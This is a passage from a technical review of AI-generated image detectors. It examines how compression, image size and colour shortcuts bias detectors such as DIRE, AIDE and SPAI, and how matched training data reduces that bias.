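*AEROBLADE* (2024) had found an even clearer case shortly before. DIRE, a well-known detector, uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise and rebuild it. It then classifies the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and the rebuilt version, on the theory that a diffusion model can rebuild generated images more accurately than photographs. DIRE's developers released these difference images as JPEGs for photographs and PNGs for fakes, probably because their code copied the input file's format.

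*AEROBLADE* reports that saving the fakes' difference images as JPEGs at quality 95 cut accuracy from at least 99.6% to about 50%, with nearly everything labelled real. A second test used 1,000 difference images, all from generated pictures, with half saved as JPEGs. Three DIRE classifiers separated the two halves with 99.7–99.9% accuracy, labelling the JPEGs real. When all 1,000 images were PNGs, the classifiers labelled nearly all of them fake. Since every picture was generated, the classifiers could only have been separating the halves by format.

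*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) shows how this affects test results. DIRE's ROC-AUC was 0.997 when the real images came from ImageNet or COCO, both JPEG collections. It was worse than guessing with FFHQ (0.397) and RAISE (0.455), whose photographs are uncompressed. LSUN is an exception, since it also consists of JPEGs but DIRE reached only 0.534 with it.

### Image size as a second cue

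GenImage's fixed image sizes give detectors another possible shortcut. The baseline detector resizes every input to 224×224 pixels. A typical photograph of about 450×450 shrinks to half its width and height, while a 256×256 fake from GLIDE hardly changes, so the strength of the resizing traces helps predict whether an image is fake. Photographs that aren't square also lose more detail along one side than the other. Cropping avoids the resizing traces, but objects in a crop still appear larger or smaller depending on the size of the original.

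Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors were less accurate on photographs closer in size to the fakes in their training data. They tested detectors retrained on equally compressed files, because the original ones recognised ImageNet's JPEGs almost perfectly at any size. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128×128 images did well on most photographs but poorly on those with a side of 100–150 pixels. The ADM detector did worst near 256 pixels and slightly above, and the Midjourney detector got worse as photographs grew larger.

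Stable Diffusion showed no clear trend. Its images are about as large as most of the photographs, so size was less useful in training. The detector might still use size for images of unusual sizes.

This evidence is weaker than that from the compression test because it compares different photographs instead of two versions of the same one, and small photographs in ImageNet may differ from large ones in ways besides size. Some of the size ranges also contained very few images.

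### Retraining on matched files

To remove the compression cue, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs saved at JPEG quality 96 and compressed an equal number of fakes to the same quality. The retrained detectors were much less sensitive to compression. Average accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.2% on test images at quality 95, and from 50.6% to 55.1% at quality 60.

Matching image sizes as well left far fewer usable photographs, so they did this only for the three generators with 512×512 output. They took photographs from all of GenImage's training subsets, keeping those at JPEG quality 96 whose height and width were both between 450 and 550 pixels. They also used equal numbers of real and generated images from each ImageNet class, and applied the same 450-pixel centre crop to every training image before resizing. These rules cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

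The table gives accuracy averaged over all eight test generators, for ResNet-50 and for Swin-T, a classifier with a newer transformer design:

| Training generator | ResNet-50, original files | ResNet-50, matched files | Swin-T, original files | Swin-T, matched files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.2% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.3% | 83.4% | 74.9% | 86.8% |
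| Wukong | 71.6% | 80.9% | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| Average | 71.7% | 82.7% | 74.1% | 85.8% |

The average gain was 11.1 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 11.7 for Swin-T, with less than a quarter of the training data. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because the researchers tested the new detectors on fakes compressed to quality 96 and the old detectors on the original PNGs, which suited the old detectors better.

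Most of the gain probably came from the size-matching stage, since equal compression alone had improved accuracy across generators only slightly. But that stage also changed the cropping and balanced the classes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of size. Accuracy fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on Wukong images, which have the same dimensions. The shared size had presumably raised the earlier scores.

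The researchers were surprised that equal compression brought even a slight gain. Every GenImage subset has the same JPEG mismatch, so relying on it should have helped a detector move from one generator to another. They suggested that the original detectors might have learned to separate genuine JPEG marks from one generator's imitation of them, because some diffusion models imitate the JPEG patterns in their training photographs. A detector trained this way would transfer badly to other generators.

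Matching the real and fake files doesn't remove every unwanted difference. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of images from the web, while GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet. So a detector could still learn the difference in style between the two collections.

Without looking inside the networks, Grommelt and colleagues noticed the mismatch from the datasets' file formats and sizes, then confirmed the compression shortcut with a matched-pair test that needed only the detector's outputs. Anyone who can submit images to a detector could repeat that test, but they would first have to suspect compression.

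### Which later work removed the mismatch

GenImage is still a standard test set. Two groups have retested published detectors on versions with compressed fakes. Chen and colleagues used quality 96, and *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm* used a quality close to that of the photographs. The table compares their results with accuracies on the original files from *Improving Synthetic Image Detection Towards Generalization* (2024), the paper that introduced SAFE:

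| Detector | Original files | Compressed fakes, Chen and colleagues | Compressed fakes, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 95.6% | 50.3% | not tested |
| NPR | 77.2% | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| FatFormer | 76.9% | 62.8% | 61.5% |
| UnivFD | 70.8% | 64.1% | 65.5% |

The two retests agree closely, and a detector that had seemed close to solving the benchmark did no better than chance. But both groups compressed only the fakes, and even mild compression damages the fine pixel-level structure that SAFE and NPR look for. The drops in performance could come from that damage as well as from the detectors having used JPEG compression as a shortcut.

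Some researchers now give every image the same final compression. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* saves all of its images as JPEGs with identical settings, and *Déjà VAE* re-saves every test image at quality 95. This compression may put some methods at a disadvantage on fakes that would otherwise be uncompressed.

Other papers have kept the mismatch and checked its effect. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) used JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in its main experiments. It then retrained the detector on PNGs alone, and the detector still did well on PNGs and on JPEGs at qualities 95 and 75. In one dataset used by *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), all the photographs have one set of JPEG rounding steps and all the fakes have another, so the file header alone is enough to tell them apart. The detectors did badly on a second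 dataset made up of screenshots, and the paper acknowledges that they may simply have lost a compression cue.

Detectors that don't train on labelled fakes seem less vulnerable to this format mismatch. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested several on 1,500 GenImage images. Saving every image as a JPEG at quality 95 before testing changed the overall ROC-AUC by at most 0.01. But the mismatch distorted a robustness test. One method appeared to improve from 0.740 to 0.762 under heavy compression, and saving the files at quality 95 first halved that rise.

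A mismatch in the training files doesn't always become a shortcut. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) deliberately compressed real training videos with one codec and generated ones with another, which noticeably affected the accuracy of only one of the networks it trained. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tests for the problem more fully by pairing different versions of the real images, such as JPEG, WebP and repeatedly reposted copies, with different versions of the fakes. Most trained detectors' results varied widely between pairings, and a pairing that worsened one detector's results could improve another's.

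## Colour in a detector that worked across generators

Grommelt and colleagues suspected compression from the start because they could see the mismatch in the file formats. In *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) started without a particular feature in mind. They wanted to know why the detector by Wang and colleagues, trained only on ProGAN images, also recognised images from other GANs. They looked inside the network and found that it depended heavily on colour, which surprised them because most research at the time concentrated on frequency patterns.

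They examined the published ResNet-50 and a smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, which they trained the same way. They tested both on images from ProGAN and from six GANs not used in training. For each test they chose a threshold that balanced the errors on real and generated images, so their accuracies are mostly higher than those Wang and colleagues reported.

### Heatmaps that revealed nothing

The researchers began by using two methods to make attribution maps for fakes that the ResNet-50 had scored at 95% or higher. Guided Grad-CAM combines a coarse map of the regions that raised the score with a fine map of the pixels the score was sensitive to. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it.

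Suppose a neuron has relevance R and receives inputs x₁, x₂, … through weights w₁, w₂, …. In the convolutional layers, which make up nearly all of the network, input i receives

Rᵢ = R · max(0, wᵢxᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, wₖxₖ).

If R is 8 and the weighted inputs are 3, 1 and −2, the inputs receive 6, 2 and 0. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms the heatmap. The last layer used a slightly different rule, which lets some neurons receive negative relevance because they counted against a "fake" verdict.

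Both methods produced maps that looked random for the detector. When the researchers applied the methods to an ordinary ImageNet classifier using the same images, the maps highlighted cats' eyes and whiskers and the wheels of cars, so the methods did work on these images. The researchers attributed the failure on the detector to the maps' focus on location, which helps little when a cue is spread over the whole image.

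### Ranking the channels

Each convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called channels, or feature maps. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. The ResNet-50 has about 27,000 channels, too many to inspect by eye, so the researchers needed a way to rank them.

They ran LRP on 1,000 ProGAN fakes, which gave every position in every channel a relevance. Their forensic feature relevance statistic, ω, is a channel's positive relevance divided by the total absolute relevance of its layer, averaged over the images:

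ω(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σₚ max(0, rᵢ(c, p)) / Σ |rᵢ(c′, p)| ].

Here rᵢ(c, p) is the relevance of position p in channel c for image i, N is 1,000, and the sum in the denominator covers all positions in all channels c′ of the layer.

For example, take a layer with three channels of two positions each:

| Channel | Relevance at the two positions | Positive relevance | Share of the layer's total (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
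| A | 4, 2 | 6 | 0.50 |
| B | 3, −1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| C | 0, −2 | 0 | 0 |

If a second image gives shares of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.10, the averages are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.05, and channel A ranks first.

Ranking channels by these shares across the whole network favours narrow layers, which in a ResNet-50 are mostly the early ones. The shares in one layer can't add up to more than 1, so the average share is at most 1/64 in a layer of 64 channels and at most 1/2,048 in a layer of 2,048.

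### Switching channels off

The researchers set the 114 highest-ranked channels to zero and reran the detector. They did the same with 114 random channels, averaging over five draws, and with 114 of the lowest-ranked. The table shows the share of fakes the ResNet-50 caught:

| Generator | Nothing removed | Top 114 removed | Random 114 removed | Lowest 114 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100% | 3.2% | 96.1% | 100% |
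| StyleGAN2 | 95.0% | 11.3% | 96.9% | 95.0% |
| StyleGAN | 95.6% | 13.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| BigGAN | 85.1% | 18.3% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| CycleGAN | 92.6% | 17.4% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| StarGAN | 89.3% | 35.9% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| GauGAN | 96.4% | 18.8% | 97.1% | 96.4% |

The detector relied on less than half a percent of its channels for most of its detection. The channels were ranked using only ProGAN fakes, but removing the top-ranked ones also reduced detection of fakes from the other six GANs. This is good evidence that the detector used many of the same channels for all seven. After the removal, it still classified 86–99% of real images correctly, but only because it called almost everything real. An EfficientNet-B0 detector with its top 27 channels removed detected at most 7% of any GAN's images.

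The researchers made a judgement call in choosing 114 channels, aiming for the smallest set whose removal badly damaged detection across generators. Removing only 29 channels cut detection of ProGAN images to 40.7%, but PR-AUC was still 0.986, so the detector could still rank the fakes above the photographs even though it scored many of them below the threshold. Removing 114 lowered PR-AUC to 0.70. With 228 removed, the network labelled about three quarters of the real images in the StyleGAN test as fake, which looks more like general damage than the loss of a particular cue.

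The random control is probably a little too weak. If the researchers drew the random channels from the whole network, most came from wide, late layers. The top 114 probably include more channels from early layers, and removing those disturbs every layer that follows. Drawing the random channels from the same layers as the top ones would have been a fairer comparison, but the difference in layers alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 3.2% and 96.1%.

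### From channels to colour

To learn what the top channels responded to, the researchers found the position where each channel had its highest relevance in an image, then ran LRP backwards from that position alone. This gave one small region of the image per channel. When they compared the regions from all seven GANs, those for many channels were repeatedly patches of the same colour. For other channels, they were places where brightness changed rapidly, which suggests a texture or frequency cue. Colour was still only a hypothesis at this stage, because it rested on people looking at patches.

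Converting the fakes to greyscale tested whether the detector relied on colour. In both networks, the median predicted probability that an image was fake fell by more than 89% for every GAN not seen in training, but hardly changed for ProGAN, the GAN used in training.

The researchers also compared each top channel's strongest response to the colour and greyscale versions of the same fakes, using a statistical test for a difference in medians. By this test, 68–87% of the top channels in the ResNet-50 and 37–52% of those in the EfficientNet-B0 depended on colour, with the share varying by GAN. These percentages lack a baseline, such as the share among randomly chosen channels. Networks trained on colour photographs generally have many colour-sensitive channels, so it is hard to say how unusual the figures are.

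The accuracy figures are less dramatic than the fall in the median. These are for the ResNet-50:

| Generator | Fakes caught, colour | Fakes caught, greyscale | PR-AUC, colour | PR-AUC, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100% | 81.5% | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| StyleGAN2 | 95.0% | 61.9% | 0.991 | 0.891 |
| StyleGAN | 95.6% | 84.8% | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| BigGAN | 85.1% | 48.8% | 0.904 | 0.752 |
| CycleGAN | 92.6% | 41.0% | 0.979 | 0.842 |
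| StarGAN | 89.3% | 60.7% | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| GauGAN | 96.4% | 78.8% | 0.988 | 0.976 |

A fake whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.05 still ranks above a photograph with a score of 0.001, so the median score for fakes can fall sharply while the detector still ranks them above photographs. Removing colour barely worsened the ranking for GauGAN and StyleGAN, but seriously worsened it for CycleGAN and BigGAN. The detector clearly used colour, but it also used other cues that worked on unseen generators.

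### Retraining with greyscale images

To fix this, the researchers retrained both networks with a random half of the training images, both real and generated, converted to greyscale. The retrained ResNet-50 caught 81.8% of greyscale CycleGAN images, up from 41.0%, and 88.8% of greyscale BigGAN images, up from 48.8%. The BigGAN gain came partly from labelling more images as generated, including real ones, since accuracy on the greyscale real images in that test fell from 85.8% to 72.7%.

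The repair barely affected performance on ordinary colour images, changing PR-AUC by at most 0.013 for any generator. This somewhat weakens the researchers' description of colour as "critical" for detection across generators, because a detector that relied on colour much less than the original did transferred about equally well.

The test still marked 32–56% of the repaired network's top channels as colour-dependent. Many of the others responded to patterns such as wheels and zebra stripes. Real photographs also contain wheels and stripes, so the patches don't show what about these patterns suggested a fake.

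### Whether the colour cue comes from the generators

Colour could be a trace of generation or an accident of the training data, and there are good reasons to expect a trace. McCloskey and Albright (2018), in *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues*, pointed out that ProGAN's last layer mixes 16 internal channels into red, green and blue with weights quite unlike a camera's colour filters. The weights for the three colours overlap heavily, and some are negative, which is impossible for a sensor that counts light. But their detector based on colour histograms was barely better than guessing, with ROC-AUCs of 0.56 and 0.54. They suspected this was partly because they had adapted a network built to detect altered focus. Counting over-exposed pixels, which GANs rarely produce, worked better (0.70). But over-exposure can't be the main cue that greyscale conversion removed, because a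 white pixel stays white in greyscale.

Li, Li and colleagues (2018) reported stronger evidence in *Detection of Deep Network Generated Images Using Disparities in Color Components*. They separated luminance (brightness) from chrominance (hue and saturation) in 10,000 real faces and 10,000 generated by a GAN trained on the same collection, so the subjects were similar. On their measure of distance, the two sets were more than 0.06 apart in all four chrominance components they tried, but less than 0.02 apart in luminance and in red, green and blue taken separately. They reasoned that a generator learns to match photographs in red, green and blue, but nothing makes it reproduce the relations between those colours.

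Newer generators leave colour traces too. *CoDA* (2026) paired photographs with generated images of the same scenes, 2,000 pairs per generator, and the colour statistics still differed. *Chroma Clues* suggests a cause for models like Stable Diffusion, whose decoder is trained partly with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. Noise in luminance raised LPIPS much more than equally strong noise in chrominance, so training penalises colour errors only lightly. This can't explain the colour traces in ProGAN's images, because ProGAN learned from its opposing network rather than from LPIPS.

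But the traces differ between generators. In *CHROMA*, Sotelo, Gardella and Musé (2026) measured how the colour channels of an image vary together within small windows. They trained one detector on images from a latent diffusion model and another on the same images plus these measurements. Adding the measurements raised ROC-AUC for most diffusion models but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.09 for DALL-E 3 and from 0.49 to 0.09 for Adobe Firefly. The second detector therefore consistently rated fakes from those two generators as more real than the photographs. The ProGAN-trained detector averaged only 51% accuracy on the seven newer generators in *Chroma Clues*.

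The detector could also have learned a colour cue from its training data. Wang and colleagues took their real training images from LSUN, a JPEG collection, and JPEG encoders usually store chrominance at half resolution and round it more coarsely than luminance. A detector could therefore learn that real images have smoother colour, a difference that greyscale conversion would remove. Chandrasegaran and colleagues repeated the greyscale test with an EfficientNet-B0 trained on BigGAN images, and the median fell by more than 58% for every unseen GAN. This makes a quirk of ProGAN's training set a less likely explanation, but the real images used with BigGAN's came from ImageNet, which is also a JPEG collection, so JPEG compression could still explain the result.

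Judging from the patches, many channels seem to have responded to particular colours rather than to fine colour texture, which counts somewhat against the JPEG explanation. A direct test of that explanation would be to save uncompressed photographs twice, once with full-resolution chrominance and once with half-resolution, and compare the detector's scores.

### Whether greyscale images were merely unfamiliar

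The original detectors had trained on colour images, so greyscale input may have confused them for reasons unrelated to any cue. Chandrasegaran and colleagues checked this with an ImageNet classifier of the same EfficientNet-B0 design. Greyscale conversion lowered its median probability for the correct class by only 17%. They also noted that each detector's median probability hardly fell on images from the GAN it had trained on, although those images had also been converted to greyscale.

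Neither check is conclusive. An ImageNet classifier can recognise a cat by its shape, which greyscale doesn't change, but greyscale may more easily disrupt a detector that relies on faint traces. The detectors were also so confident on images from their own training GAN that they could lose a lot of evidence before their scores changed.

Detectors may also label unfamiliar images "real" by default. *Fusion Under Component Failure* describes earlier work in which detectors classed anything they didn't recognise as a known kind of fake as "real". That would produce the same pattern as losing a colour cue, with greyscale fakes passing as real and greyscale photographs still labelled real. The repair fits both explanations, because training on greyscale images makes them familiar and also discourages the use of colour.

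A better test would keep every image in colour. An experimenter could reproduce photographs with the GAN simulator by Zhang and colleagues, swap the chrominance between each photograph and its reproduction, and see whether the detector's verdict depends on the luminance or the chrominance. This would only cover colour errors that the simulator introduces.

The detector very probably relied on colour for unseen GANs, and unfamiliarity probably exaggerated the effect. Not every model needs colour, since Asperti (2026) reports in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* that human and AI-made paintings remain largely separate in CLIP's internal representation even in greyscale.

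### A sparse autoencoder study without a proper ablation

Ranking a network's channels does not identify what they detect. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to produce features that are easier to name. In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) applied SAEs to a fake-face detector built on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, a general image-and-text model, using 250 real and 250 fake faces. The detector was nearly perfect on its training images, but they did not report its accuracy on new ones.

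The faces came from a public collection that, according to *LightFFDNets* (2024), pairs photographs from FFHQ with StyleGAN faces. High accuracy on such faces can mean little. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, which uses another set that pairs FFHQ with StyleGAN, the file header alone separates the classes.

Sahoo and Junkin trained SAEs on activations from several layers and mainly reported activity statistics. In the main experiments, 5–15% of the features were active for a typical image, though the appendix gives 20.8%. They then added four kinds of flaw to ten faces, each at eight strengths. The flaws were warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, blur around the edge of the face, and a colour mismatch between the face and the surrounding skin. Only a few hundred of the 16,384 features correlated above 0.5 with a flaw's strength, and over 80% were below 0.2. One feature followed warping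 so closely that they called it a "warping detector". They concluded that the model detects flaws such as misaligned geometry and blurred boundaries.

The correlations don't support that conclusion, because a feature can track a property perfectly without affecting the verdict. Suppose a detector's score is 2a + 0b, where a and b are features. Even if b is active on every fake and no photograph, deleting it doesn't change the score. This could be the case here, because Qwen2-VL's encoder learned to represent images for general use. It would probably contain features for blur and distortion even if nobody had trained it to detect fakes.

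The choice of flaws weakens the inference further. Blurred edges and mismatched skin are typical of face swaps, in which software pastes one face onto another picture. StyleGAN generates the whole image at once, so its faces have no seam to blur, and the detector probably used something else to separate the 500 training faces. The SAE also had 16,384 features but only 500 images to learn from, so some features may reflect chance patterns in those images.

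In the study's interventions, altering activations in the first block of the network changed the detector's output by up to 50 points, compared with about 13 in the last block. Strengthening selected SAE features raised accuracy, and weakening them lowered it. But Sahoo and Junkin did not compare these effects with those of equally large changes to random features. Without that comparison, the results may show only that disturbing a network changes its output, particularly when the disturbance comes early.

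*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more informative design for a classifier of aircraft photographs. It blurs the part of the image where an SAE feature is most active and compares the effect with that of blurring a random part. In a separate test, it suppresses the feature inside the network. The second test is more useful for fake-image detectors, because a cue like a colour imbalance may not be confined to one part of the image.

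## Six published detectors under compression, resizing and rotation

The JPEG test by Grommelt and colleagues and the greyscale test by Chandrasegaran and colleagues each changed one image property and covered one family of detectors. Ricker and colleagues turned this kind of matched-pair test into a standard procedure, BIAS-ID. It applies ordinary changes, such as compression and resizing, to real and generated images at many strengths, and summarises how far and in which direction a detector's scores move. They tested six published detectors with it and found none completely unbiased.

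### Bias and lack of robustness

A detector lacks robustness if changing the images makes it less accurate. The change may have destroyed the traces the detector relies on, or the detector may not have been trained on similar images. Here, a detector is biased if the change pushes its scores towards one label, whether the image is real or fake. This usually means that the real and fake training images were processed differently. More varied training images may fix a lack of robustness, but bias is a reason to check how the training set was assembled.

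Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two, so BIAS-ID uses the score shift, C(T(x)) − C(x). The shift for a single image means little, so the procedure averages it separately over a set of real images and a set of generated ones.

Suppose a detector's average score is 0.1 for photographs and 0.9 for fakes. If compression removes some of the evidence the detector uses, the averages might become 0.3 and 0.7. The shifts of +0.2 and −0.2 add up to zero, so the detector is less certain but has no overall shift toward either label. If the detector has instead learned to treat compressed images as real, the averages might become 0.02 and 0.40, with shifts of −0.08 and −0.50. Lost evidence is a poor explanation for this second pattern, because the detector now rates the photographs as more real.

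The aggregated transform sensitivity (ATS) condenses this into one number:

ATS = (1/|L|) Σ | mean shift of real images at level l + mean shift of fakes at level l |, summed over the levels l in L.

L is the set of strengths tested, for example ten JPEG quality settings. ATS runs from 0 to 2. Each class also has its own ATS, which is the mean shift averaged over the strengths in L, with its sign kept.

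The researchers checked the measure on the three detectors described earlier, which differed only in how their training images were compressed. Each detector added a single trainable layer to a fixed CLIP model and learned from 800 photographs and 800 images from the generator FLUX, with another 200 of each for testing. ATS for JPEG was 0.053 when both classes were randomly compressed, 1.059 when only the photographs were compressed (at quality 90) and 0.876 when only the fakes were compressed. CLIP's developers didn't build it to recognise compression, but its features evidently contain enough information about it for one layer to detect.

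The first detector's 0.053 is slightly more than the sum of its two class averages. This can happen because the formula takes the absolute value at each level before averaging, so a shift towards "fake" at one quality setting can't cancel a shift towards "real" at another. UnivFD, one of the published detectors, shows the effect more clearly. At JPEG quality 90, its average score fell by 0.02 for photographs and 0.12 for fakes, but at quality 10 it rose by 0.38 and 0.14. Over all ten settings, the class averages are +0.063 and −0.073, which nearly cancel, while the overall ATS is 0.151.

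ATS can also be misleading because it uses 0.5 as the score for a detector with no evidence, but a detector may have learned to call an image real unless it finds a generation trace. If such a detector already scores photographs close to 0, erasing the traces lowers the scores of the fakes and leaves those of the photographs unchanged. ATS would then be large, although the detector had only lost its evidence. The change in the photographs' scores is usually more informative than the change in the fakes' scores, because photographs have no generation traces to lose.

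### JPEG and WebP

The main test used 1,000 photographs and fakes from ten generators. The photographs come from RAISE, a collection of raw, uncompressed camera images. The fakes come from an extended version of Synthbuster, whose prompts describe the RAISE photographs, so the two sets have similar subjects. The researchers repeated everything on a second pair of collections, CLIC2020 and SynthCLIC.

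Three of the detectors are built on CLIP. UnivFD adds one linear layer to CLIP's final output, RINE also uses CLIP's intermediate layers, and DRCT trains on photographs and reconstructed copies of them. AIDE combines CLIP with features from the highest- and lowest-frequency patches of an image. SPAI learns what the spectra of real images look like and flags images whose spectra don't match. B-Free is the detector from *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm*. The table gives the six detectors' average scores on unaltered images and how much those scores change under JPEG compression, averaged over qualities from 100 to 10.

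| Detector | Photographs, unaltered | Fakes, unaltered | Shift, photographs | Shift, fakes | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.07 | 0.34 | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.35 | 0.84 | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| RINE | 0.25 | 0.76 | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| AIDE | 0.64 | 0.80 | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |
| SPAI | 0.12 | 0.87 | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| B-Free | 0.02 | 0.93 | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |

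AIDE's ATS is about the same as that of the detector deliberately trained on compressed photographs. Saving the photographs as JPEGs at quality 100, which barely alters the pixels, lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.14. Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE relies on frequency information, which JPEG disturbs. That is surely part of the explanation, but disturbing that information wouldn't alone make photographs look so much more real. A simpler explanation is that AIDE learned to associate JPEG compression with real photographs. It was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes, the combination found in one of GenImage's subsets, where the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are not.

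AIDE also shows how accuracy can hide a bias. Its accuracy rose with compression in this test, and its ROC-AUC rose from 0.62 on unaltered images to 0.77 at JPEG quality 10. Anyone checking only those figures would conclude that AIDE performs unusually well under compression.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If nearly all of AIDE's scores are close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.64 on photographs means it gets about 36% of them right, and an average of 0.80 on fakes means it catches about 80%. Its balanced accuracy is then 58%. At quality 30 the averages are 0.11 and 0.31, so it gets about 89% of photographs right and catches about 31% of fakes, for a balanced accuracy of 60%. Compression removed many false alarms but also made AIDE miss many more fakes, and the two effects roughly offset each other. If someone compressed only the fakes, AIDE would miss most of them and still raise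 false alarms on the untouched photographs.

SPAI's results are less clear. The researchers say that JPEG compression makes it, like AIDE, drift towards "real", but their figures show its scores for photographs moving slightly towards "fake" on average. The drift towards "real" does appear at quality 10, the strongest setting, where SPAI's average score was 0.00 for photographs and 0.05 for fakes.

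UnivFD has little bias, but it isn't much use here either. Its average score for unaltered fakes is only 0.34, so it would miss most of them at a threshold of 0.5. A detector can have a low ATS and still work poorly, because a low ATS means only that a change doesn't favour one label.

WebP, another common compression format, had quite different effects. DRCT's average score for photographs rose from 0.35 to 0.68 at the highest WebP quality and to 0.94 at quality 60, so it took nearly all of them for fakes. RINE's average score for fakes fell from 0.76 to about 0.25. The researchers guess that the detectors hadn't seen WebP files in training. If so, the shifts reflect unfamiliarity more than a learned link between WebP and a label, but the method can't distinguish the two. Either way, DRCT may take someone's photograph for a fake after a website converts it to WebP.

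Measurements like these can be made with few images. With only 50 per generator, AIDE's ATS was 1.128 instead of 1.074, which supports the same conclusion. Small shifts are less stable, and SPAI's average shift for photographs was +0.209 with 50 images but +0.099 with 1,000. The researchers found that 500 images per generator generally gave values close to the full results.

### Resizing, rotation and greyscale

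The remaining tests produced large shifts even in detectors that had handled JPEG well. These are some of the clearest cases, as average scores before and after the change:

| Detector and change | Photographs | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI, enlarged to twice the size | 0.12 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.96 |
| UnivFD, reduced to half the size | 0.07 → 0.03 | 0.34 → 0.13 |
| B-Free, reduced to 55% of the size | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.93 → 0.70 |
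| UnivFD, turned by 90° | 0.07 → 0.46 | 0.34 → 0.50 |
| B-Free, turned by 90° | 0.02 → 0.34 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| RINE, greyscale | 0.25 → 0.16 | 0.76 → 0.42 |
| SPAI, greyscale | 0.12 → 0.00 | 0.87 → 0.00 |

UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI tended to score enlarged images higher, and UnivFD and SPAI scored reduced ones lower. Enlarging a photograph fills in new pixels from their neighbours, as a generator's upsampling does. A detector that relies on upsampling traces could therefore be finding them in a photograph that someone had merely enlarged.

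AIDE responded erratically to enlargement. On SynthCLIC, its average for fakes was 0.68 at 1.4 times the original size, 0.85 at 1.5 times and 0.49 at 1.6 times. The researchers think AIDE may not have been trained on resized images.

Rotation by 90° is the cleanest test because it moves every pixel without changing its value. Even so, B-Free's average score for photographs rose from 0.02 to 0.34, while its average for fakes did not change. Lorch and Böhme had earlier blamed such failures on detectors overfitting to directional patterns that the autoencoder leaves in generated images. But Ricker and colleagues found that rotation affected photographs more than fakes, with average shifts of 0.162 and 0.13, so that explanation is at best incomplete. The detectors seem to have learned something about which way up photographs normally are, or about the direction of fine patterns in them.

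Greyscale conversion made SPAI label practically everything real, possibly because its training photographs included greyscale ones and it learned to associate missing colour with real images. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.68, so its scores, though tiny, still separated fakes from real images better than chance. B-Free's average for fakes fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. Good detection therefore doesn't have to depend on colour, although the ProGAN-trained detector in the previous section clearly used it.

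### Matching the training images

If bias comes from differences between the real and fake training images, the obvious remedy is to remove them. Grommelt and colleagues addressed one difference by compressing the fakes to match the photographs. A more ambitious approach is to make each fake from a photograph, so that the two share the same subject, composition and size, and ideally the same processing history.

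Captioning a photograph and giving the caption to an image generator produces only a loose match. DRCT stays much closer to the original. As Chen and colleagues describe it, an autoencoder compresses the photograph into a small grid, a diffusion model adds noise to the grid and removes it again, and the decoder turns the result back into an image. The copy shows nearly the same scene, but it has been through a generator. Denoising can still change small details, so Rajan and colleagues (2025) left it out and passed the photograph only through the autoencoder:

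x̂ = D(E(x)),

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. This is cheaper, and the copy matches the photograph almost pixel for pixel. What remains to be learned is mostly the decoder's trace.

B-Free's fakes are photographs redrawn by a diffusion model, some with part of the content changed. The best evidence that this helps is a comparison in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm*, which trained the same network on these matched images and on D3, a public dataset with fakes from four generators of the Stable Diffusion family. Across ten test sources (seven generators and three social networks), calibration error, the typical gap between the probability a detector gives and how often it is right, was 0.126 with D3 and 0.040 with the matched images. Log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, fell from 0.31 to 0.14 and improved on every source except Stable Diffusion 3.5. FLUX remained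 difficult, though its log loss fell from 1.07 to 0.40.

Matching by reconstruction has the flaw that Chen and colleagues exposed with SAFE: the copies contain more fine detail than the JPEG originals, and a detector can learn that difference instead. Their method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), corrects this in three steps:

1. It passes the photograph through an autoencoder.
2. It applies a cosine transform to both images and replaces the copy's coefficients above a chosen frequency with those of the photograph.
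3. It blends the two images pixel by pixel, x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn, with r drawn at random between 0 and a set maximum.

If a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 110 in the corrected copy, blending with r = 0.3 gives 107. The label is still "fake", so the detector has to learn from a weaker version of the trace.

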